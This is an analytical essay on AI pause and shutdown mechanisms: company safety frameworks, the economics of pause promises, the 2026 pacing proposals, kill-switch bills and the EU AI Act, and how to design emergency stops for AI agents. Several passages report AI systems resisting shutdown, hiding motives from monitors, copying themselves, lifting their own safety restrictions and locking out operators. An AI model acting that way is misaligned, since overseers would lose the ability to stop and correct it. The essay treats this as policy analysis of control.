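The new policy is stricter in some ways. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, must approve the report. This makes the exception for rivals more visible than when it was in a footnote. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company can do that, so the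 clarification doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

### What four other companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* all include something like a tripwire, a condition meant to trigger a response. The companies revise these documents often, so this comparison applies only to the 2025 versions.

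| Company | Trigger | Response | If rivals go ahead | What allows it to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No deployment at High, and no further development at Critical, without safeguards | It may lower its requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly | Safeguards that its leaders judge sufficient |
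| Google DeepMind | Signs that a model is near a "critical capability level" | It may put deployment or development on hold | Its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Adequate safeguards |
| Meta | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, or help substantially with one | Stop development in the worst cases; otherwise don't release | No separate exception, but "uniquely" leaves out help that people can get elsewhere | Safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate" |
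| xAI | Test scores for dangerous answers and dishonesty, or signs that a running system makes a catastrophe more likely | More safeguards, or a temporary full shutdown | No specific rule | A more targeted response |

Two of these promises used to be firmer. In 2024, Karnofsky quoted Google DeepMind as saying that it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or add protocols such as better early-warning tests, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. By 2025, the company said only that it might put deployment or development on hold. OpenAI's earlier framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version added the exception for rivals.

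Exceptions for rivals may be reasonable. As with Fable 5, withholding a model prevents little harm if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But companies can each use the others as a reason not to pause, so that none of them does. OpenAI's version guards against this slightly better than most because the company must announce that it is using the exception.

These documents mostly govern decisions about what to train or release next. Perez found that none of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume. Company policies have similar gaps, but Anthropic's 2024 policy did provide for halting a model already in use, as does xAI's promise of a temporary shutdown. The closest Anthropic's current policy comes is to mention "pausing development and/or deployment" as something the company would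 consider.

Even xAI's promise includes no deadline for the shutdown and no fallback for customers, and xAI itself decides whether the danger is great enough to justify it.

### Why the promise is hardest to keep when it falls due

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a general problem with promises in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses there. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the government's best choice. People can foresee this, so they build. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

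A promise to pause has a similar weakness. Suppose it brings a company a benefit B straight away, from customers who trust it more, researchers who want to work there and politicians who see less need for regulation. Let q be the chance that the promise ever falls due, C the cost of pausing, and D the harm to the company itself that the pause would prevent. Making the promise and keeping it is worthwhile if

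B + q(D − C) > 0.

By the time the promise falls due, the company has already had the benefit B. If breaking the promise would cost it R, it will keep the promise only if

D + R > C.

In an invented example, B is $100 million, q is 10% and C is $600 million. The pause would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, but the company would bear only a fifth of that harm, so D is $200 million. The promise is worth $60 million to the company at the time it is made. When the promise falls due, keeping it would lose the company $400 million, so the company will break it unless doing so would cost at least as much in fines, lost customers or departing staff. Society would gain $400 million from the pause. If customers and recruits can foresee this, they have no reason to give the company the $100 million.

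A company can avoid a promised pause without openly breaking its promise. It can decide that the model hasn't quite reached the threshold, or revise the policy first. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a self-serving revision from a sensible one.

Competition raises C. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half of its lead in a six-week pause. Owning company stock also raises C for the people who decide whether to pause. A manager with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000 if a pause cut the share price by 10%.

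But investors don't always punish delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on November 30, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, when the company announced it was postponing work on its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially because the delay was only a few weeks. Investors might react very differently to an indefinite pause.

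### What a costly promise can achieve

Because a pause is expensive, governments and rivals can learn something from it, while they would learn almost nothing from a free gesture. A company that cares little about safety will rarely give up hundreds of millions of dollars for it, so one that does probably either cares a lot or has found something alarming.

The signal isn't perfectly clear, because a company may want a pause for reasons other than safety. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says it is "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in if its competitors stop development. A company might also call a delay a safety measure when the real reason is that it is short of computing power or the model isn't ready.

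A binding promise could do more than send a signal, since it could change what rivals do. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or continue, and the numbers show how good each result is for them:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 0, rival 4 |
| Company continues | Company 4, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. A company that promises to pause unconditionally leaves itself worse off, because its rival can then continue and get 4.

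Now suppose the company binds itself to pause if and only if the rival does. The rival can no longer get 4, only 3 by pausing or 1 by continuing, so it pauses. A conditional promise can therefore restrain a race better than an unconditional one, and Anthropic's move to conditions in version 3 was not simply a retreat.

This works only if each side can check what the other is doing. Once the rival has paused, the company would get 4 by secretly continuing, and the rival knows it. The rival must also be able to meet the condition on its own. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so a single developer can't secure a delay from Anthropic just by pausing.

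### The joint proposals of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and their employees began to ask for joint pauses instead of promising to pause alone. In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house group that studies AI's effects on society, published an article about AI systems that build their successors. The institute argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

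*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' call for a way to pace automated AI research, came out in July and had nearly 1,300 signatures by mid-September. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They addressed it to the US government, and did not ask for an immediate pause or promise to pause themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

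Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace together, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

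According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Agreeing that everyone should slow down requires nothing of a company until someone specifies by how much. Perez notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also committed his company to the outside evaluators. That commitment went further than an endorsement because it gave outsiders a way to check what OpenAI was doing, which a conditional promise needs.

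TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Amodei estimates that American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, so a longer pause by American companies alone would probably erase that lead.

On November 30, Amodei gave a specific figure for part of the plan. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the waiting period could grow.

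Critics thought 14 days was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the new rule is like slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

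This promise is easy to believe because C is so small. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's advantage over it. But because they lose so little, the promise may not restrain the company much. Its main value might be as practice, since the company has to find out whether it can keep a new model out of one kind of research while using it for others, which it would also need to do in a longer pause.

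The disagreement is partly about how much time safety research needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that developers can make the risks very small by slowing down and making careful choices, and that a full stop would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

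That is a pause with a criterion for resuming, but the criterion would be hard to apply because someone would have to decide when the talks had failed. The pause would at least show China that the United States was serious, which a two-week wait probably wouldn't.

There is also no agreement on what a joint rule should limit. Amodei is open to capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, but would rather block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. He thinks the second approach gives companies a reason to build safer technology, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Under a cap on computing power, a company with excellent safeguards would have to go as slowly as one with none.

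AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors a limit on the risk itself, enforced by outside assessors. Its example is a rule that no company may create more than a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month. One company could follow that rule and still create a risk of about 11% over a year. Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, so enforcement would depend on the assessors' judgment, though they would have less reason than the company to conclude that the limit was still some way off.

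### Has any company paused under its own policy?

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have stopped training a model, or withdrawn one from use, because a threshold in its own policy required it. Anthropic has come closest, by postponing pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company had decided to require better alignment and protection of model weights before training the next generation. No incident had prompted the delay, and he cited no threshold from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

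Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei refers to pretraining. Anthropic separately held back the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. This resembles an if-then commitment, since a missing safeguard led to a delay. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

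| Event | What stopped | Why | Did the company's own policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model, for nine months | Fear of misuse | No, OpenAI had no such policy yet |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Service to customers | Government order | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | General release | Government request | No |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, July 2026 | Use inside the company | The attack on Hugging Face | Apparently not |
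| Anthropic's new frontier models, 2026 | General release | Weak misuse classifiers | Not as far as the company has said |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | A higher standard for security and alignment | Not as far as the company has said |

Most of these are delayed or restricted releases, which set a company back less than halting development, because it can keep improving the model and using it internally. The pretraining delay was a voluntary pause in development, so it is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will sometimes accept a substantial setback for safety. It is weaker evidence that a developer would stop at a tripwire it had set years earlier when it wanted to go ahead.

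A voluntary delay also gives others little basis for predicting the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes to its pace earlier in the year were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

The delay to pretraining has the same weakness. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but he named no test the safeguards must pass. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company. Unless those evaluators report on the decision to resume, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic resumed because the model's safeguards were good enough or because it could not wait any longer.

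## What laws and bills require of an AI shutdown

A company can revise its promise to pause, or decide that it isn't yet time to pause. A law could take both decisions away from the company, but very few do. When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had to use export controls. The best-known bill to address this is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced on July 23, 2026.

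### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It would cover a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

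The revenue test may exempt models when they are newest and least understood. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million must come from that model alone, the act would not cover it until 2027 at the earliest. DHS could close this gap by counting revenue from all of a company's expensive models.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

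- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by lifting its own safety restrictions.

Only the second kind requires harm, so an agent that switched off a safety setting to finish a task faster could count. That is a reasonable trigger for slowing the agent down but a weak one for shutting off a model that millions of people use.

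The Lieu-Moran bill does not count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as a covered incident. It probably would not have applied to either the Hugging Face attack or the Fable 5 suspension, although Lieu's office claimed in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that it addresses the problems behind both. The Hugging Face attack began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. DHS could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped, but the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. In the Fable 5 case, the Amazon researchers were testing the model's safeguards, and the model did what they asked.

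### A pause called a kill switch

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would have 90 days to write the rules. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling the model, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

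Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle as a requirement, but the bill only requires DHS to consider it. DHS might order a company to slow a model down and find that the company had only built ways to turn it off. The bill does require the power to suspend one pattern of use, which might be enough for a narrow problem like the Fable 5 bypass.

Despite its name, the bill requires a reversible stop. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify this. Deleting the only copy of the model would break the law. Requiring preservation is usually right, because the weights and records help investigators find out whether the alarm was real. The requirement is more awkward when thieves are about to copy the weights, but even then the company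 could probably keep one copy on an isolated machine and erase the rest.

The bill sets no criteria for resuming. A company has 48 hours to petition DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. DHS then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't answer, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

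These procedures let a company argue that the order was a mistake, but not that the danger has passed. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days while Anthropic developed a new classifier and negotiated, so a 48-hour window would have closed long before the company had a fix to show. Anthropic would then have depended on a court that would mainly consider whether the order was lawful, or on the goodwill of DHS, where an unsure official could have kept the model offline by doing nothing.

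After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the act and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a model that earns $500 million a year, but about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from one model could pay the maximum fine every day out of that revenue. DHS can also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court, which is a more serious threat to it than the fines.

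### The bill's prospects and its Senate counterpart

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and according to Broadband Breakfast he wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. Otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

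Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions.

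The House bill's thresholds largely answer Paul's question, since very little medical software takes $100 million of computing power to develop. A harder problem for Kennedy's bill is that a company that has a switch may not use it. In 340 of the incidents Perez studied, someone could have stopped the system but didn't.

A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected in mid-September that no AI bill would advance soon.

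### California's attempts

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the model, its training and every derivative the developer controlled, so it too was a reversible stop. Unlike the House bill, it would have covered models still in training. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

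Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to the same objection. Newsom issued an executive order on AI in September 2026. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but it can't give them powers over private companies beyond those in statute, so it can't replace the bill he vetoed.

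The PAUSE Act, a smaller California bill that did not become law, came closer to a complete design for a stop, with a fixed trigger, a narrow response and a condition for resuming. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the message and decided what to do. A person in crisis might have been worse off, however, if the moderator was slow.

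### The EU's stop button and the survey of forty instruments

The European Union has already enacted a stop requirement in Article 14(4)(e) of its AI Act. The people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The safe-state requirement is valuable because cutting the power isn't always safe, for instance when a system is controlling a chemical process. But Perez notes that the law doesn't specify what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

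The supplier has to build in a way to stop the system, and the organization using the system has to put someone in charge of stopping it. Public authorities can force a system off the market, but they can't order that person to stop it. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company whose turnover every quarter matched Anthropic's in its third quarter, 3% would be about $2 billion. The fine in the American bill would reach that amount after about 100 days.

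Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Some of these requirements are only distantly related to an emergency stop. The California law, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

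The figure of seven out of forty instruments makes such laws look rarer than they are, because Perez counts thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots separately and many of the other instruments are voluntary, so they couldn't contain a binding requirement. If the survey counted the chatbot laws as one and left out international texts, technical standards and company policies, the figure would be seven out of sixteen. But only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system.

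| Law or bill | Who decides to stop | Trigger | What stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | A covered incident | Anything from one pattern of use to the whole system | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's judgment | The model | Blocked in the Senate |
| SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions it set in advance | The model, its training and derivatives the developer controls | Vetoed |
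| PAUSE Act | The chatbot's operator | Two crisis messages in 72 hours | Replies to that user | Not enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgment | One high-risk system | Enacted |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system | Enacted |
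| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer, the provider or the authorities | A serious incident | The system | In force since March 2026 |

Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibility the most complete among the national laws in the survey. He doubts that South Korea's would work in an emergency, because it spreads the power over the whole central government without an organization to exercise it.

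### Orders to delete a model

The legal remedy closest to an irreversible stop comes from consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies, including Everalbum, to delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2023 it reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

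These orders prevent a company from profiting from data it should never have used, which is a different purpose from that of an emergency stop. They also come after an investigation, when there is less need to keep the model as evidence. An official facing a dangerous model would have to act much faster and with much less information, which is why the AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve the weights.

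### Would a mandatory switch make AI safer?

A commentary in CyberScoop calls the proposed switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers could also use. The comparison is only partly fair, because an attacker who gained control of the switch could cause an outage, whereas a backdoor in encryption exposes people's secrets. The government wouldn't hold a key either, since DHS would send its order to the company, whose staff would carry it out. Companies that host their models can already turn them off, so much of this risk exists today.

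A control that can cut off every user at once is an attractive target for attackers, and an outage could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The bill doesn't require a switch that officials could operate remotely, or chips that stop working when they lose a signal; the objection would be much stronger against either of those.

The switch might also fail when people need it most. Semafor notes that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that locks out its operators by changing its servers' passwords. Supporters of the bill cite similar behavior in tests as a reason to pass it. Both sides have a point, because a law can make a company build and maintain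 a switch but can't guarantee that it will work against a system trying to evade it. Most stops don't face that problem, though. Perez found that a system resisted in only two of 1,213 incidents.

A mistaken order would also hurt people who depend on the model, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses. The sponsors say the response would match the severity of the incident. The bill does require an order to be proportionate to the incident, but not to the disruption that the stop would cause. DHS has to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not when it issues an order, so it could act on p and L in the threshold rule while ignoring C.

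Officials might also misuse the power against a company they dislike. The bill provides some protection by requiring DHS to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, report each order to Congress and defend it in court if the company sues. Anthropic had less procedural protection in June. However, the bill wouldn't stop a future administration from using export controls again.

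The last major objection is that a national switch can't reach systems run abroad or from downloaded weights. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* makes this point about copied weights, and no developer could obey an order to stop copies on strangers' computers. How much this matters depends on the danger. If one company's agents are attacking a power grid, stopping them helps even if similar models exist elsewhere. But shutting down one model does little to keep criminals from getting instructions for a weapon if they can download another that is just as good.

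Only cooperation between countries could close that gap. The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026 but has since sought an international agreement on human control of AI. On November 30, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure could help one country learn that a system running in another needs to be stopped, but the second country would still need the power to stop it.

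## What makes an emergency stop usable

A law can require a company to have an emergency stop, but someone still has to design one that works and that people will use. Factory engineers have done this for decades, and their standards are a good place to start.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table gives the definitions from Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, with a rough equivalent of each for an AI agent that edits a database.

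| Category | Machine | AI agent | Main weakness for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | End the program and cancel its passwords at once | Half-finished changes |
| 1 | Stop in a controlled way, then cut the power | Finish or undo the current change, save the agent's place, then end the program and cancel its passwords | Takes longer |
| 2 | Stop in a controlled way and keep the power on | Hold the agent between steps, still running and logged in | It can act again if the hold fails |

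According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must override every other function and be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is only for changing operating modes, not for responding to danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. This is probably because a category 2 stop leaves the machine powered, so it can start moving again.

Software doesn't have to stay on to be easy to restart, so a stop can be easy to undo without being category 2. An operator can save the agent's progress to disk, end the program and cancel its passwords. The agent then can't do anything until the operator resumes it, which takes a few minutes. For most AI agents, a good pause is therefore a category 1 stop.

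A faulty agent may not cooperate with a controlled stop, so separate software should carry out the stop and cut the agent's access after a time limit, whether or not the stop has finished. Under the guidance on agents that accompanies a 2026 consensus on AI safety research organized by Singapore, operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, when necessary, undoing its effects.

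Engineers don't rely on emergency stops as their main protection. Motor Control Warehouse, a supplier of motor controls, describes them as a "complementary protective measure", a backup for when the machine's guards and design are not enough.

### An agent halted after 4,000 records

Suppose a company has an agent raise the subscription prices of 10,000 customers by 5%, at 200 records a minute. After 20 minutes and 4,000 records, an alarm suggests that these customers' contracts don't allow the increase. The company has three options:

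- **Kill the process.** The agent stops at once, but record 4,001 may be half changed, and the agent's list of finished customers may disappear with its memory. If the alarm was false and staff restart the job from the beginning, 4,000 customers will pay 10.25% more instead of 5%.
- **Pause at a checkpoint.** The software undoes the half-finished change, saves the agent's place and then ends the program. If the alarm was false, the agent resumes at record 4,001. If it was real, 4,000 prices are still wrong, but staff know which ones.
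- **Pause, then restore the records.** Staff also copy the old records back from a backup. If the alarm was real, the prices are right again. If it was false, the agent has to repeat 20 minutes of work. Restoring whole records also erases other changes made since the backup, so if 1% of these customers had updated their addresses, 40 would lose the update.

The company should pause at a checkpoint first. A pause does little harm if the alarm is false, and the company can still restore the records later. Restoring them can usually wait until someone has checked the alarm.

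The company may not be able to put off restoring the records if it charges its customers that night. Suppose restoring the records and repeating the work would cost $2,000, while charging 4,000 wrong prices would cost $40,000 in refunds and complaints. By the threshold rule, the company should restore the records before billing if the chance that the alarm is real is above 5%. Postponing the billing by a day might be cheaper still. A backup can't recall emails that the agent has already sent to customers, so it would be wise to hold such emails until the whole job is done.

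### Speed and scope

How fast a stop needs to be depends on how fast the harm grows, and operating the switch may account for very little of the delay. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, had an outage on December 5, 2025 that affected about 28% of its web traffic. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a faulty change went out at 8:47 and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 8:50. They reversed the change at 9:11, and service was back to normal a minute later.

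Detection therefore took three minutes, diagnosis and the decision to reverse took 21, and the reversal took one. A faster switch would have saved a minute at most. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, says that the company's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed.

If the company in the invented example took 25 minutes to stop its agent, the agent would change 5,000 records in that time. An agent ten times faster would finish all 10,000 in five minutes, before anyone could stop it. The company could speed up the stop by making the trigger automatic. Limiting the agent to 20 records a minute in advance could help as much, because only 500 records would change in 25 minutes.

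A stop also has to be narrow enough that people are willing to use it. The Australian research agency CSIRO recommends a switch that turns off only the AI part of a product. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, whose features a driver can turn off while still driving the car. In the invented example, the company could cancel the agent's permission to change prices but let it keep answering customers' questions.

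However, Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, and proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop it at every point where that is possible. A company would then need separate switches for one permission, one agent and all of its agents. If it doesn't know which agent is responsible for a problem, it could pause them all briefly and release the harmless ones as it identifies them.

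### A person with the authority to stop

According to Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, one person on a factory floor must be able to trigger the emergency stop alone and must understand instantly how, without instructions. An AI company could easily end up with a stop that an engineer can trigger only after finding a manager, who then has to call a lawyer.

Even an owner who can stop a system easily may not want to. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School argued that these controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. Knight Capital's case shows the risk of having no rule for when to disconnect from the market.

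The simplest remedy is to name one person on every shift who may pause the system without asking anyone. The company could still require a second person's agreement to delete anything. It should also promise not to punish the first person for a reasonable false alarm, since otherwise they will have the same incentive to wait as everyone else.

That person also needs access during an emergency. In an earlier Cloudflare outage, on November 18, 2025, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. An AI company could make the same mistake by requiring the staff responsible for stopping an agent to log in through a system that the agent manages.

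### A fallback that can take over the work

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises businesses to plan for operating without AI. The quality of the fallback matters because, as CSIRO notes, a system's performance depends heavily on its other components once the AI is off. Baidu's self-driving minibus has a strong fallback because a staff member on board can take over by braking.

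Few companies could afford enough trained staff to take over every AI service during an emergency stop. If an AI system answers 10,000 customer requests a day and an employee can answer 50, replacing it fully would require 200 trained people. A company with 20 could answer a tenth of the requests, so it should decide beforehand which ones are urgent.

The company also has to decide what happens to work that nobody can do. In Cloudflare's November outage, a corrupted file crashed its bot-detection software, and the crash blocked ordinary traffic too. Cloudflare later decided that the software should have used safe default settings and let the traffic through, which engineers call failing open. Failing open suits a spam filter, since a few extra junk messages do little harm, but a bank whose fraud detector is off should probably hold large payments until someone can check them.

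### Drills and the Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare's December outage started when staff used a kill switch. The company was changing its systems to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so staff decided to turn the tool off with a kill switch meant for quickly disabling malfunctioning rules. Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, and staff followed the written procedure.

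Cloudflare had never used the switch on an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but the software then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none and failed. Websites behind it returned error messages instead of pages. As Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out, a system designed to improve reliability had caused the outage.

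Using the switch in a new way therefore triggered the outage, though it wasn't the only cause. The bug had existed for years, but only in an older version of the software that some customers still used. The change also went to every server within seconds, without a trial on a few first. A trial would have been easy, because the testing tool didn't affect customers and nobody needed to turn it off urgently. Cloudflare now plans to introduce such changes gradually, and says that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary".

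An emergency may not allow a gradual stop, so drills have to find the faults beforehand. Drills that only repeated the familiar use of the switch would never have revealed this bug. The post-mortem mentions four types of rule and two versions of the software, so testing every combination would have taken only eight tests. An AI company should likewise practice stopping an agent in the middle of a change, one that has started other agents, and one whose usual control system is down, as well as an idle agent in a test environment.

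A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop works. A stop that fails one time in ten would still pass ten drills in a row 35% of the time, and 30 in a row about 4% of the time. More frequent drills also find faults sooner. An unnoticed fault would last six months on average with yearly drills, but about two weeks with monthly ones. Drills also give people practice in deciding to use the stop, as the parachute training did for Cirrus pilots.

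### Restarting in stages

Cloudflare already releases new software in stages. Its employees get each version first, followed by a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the error rate or another measure goes wrong at any stage, the system automatically returns to the previous version.

The company in the invented example could restart its agent in the same way. Suppose the repair failed and the agent still gets 2% of records wrong. If the agent changes ten records and staff check them all, they have only an 18% chance of seeing an error. With 150 records, the chance is 95%. The company could decide beforehand that the agent may continue if all 150 are correct. When Claude Fable 5 went offline, nobody had published any conditions for its return.

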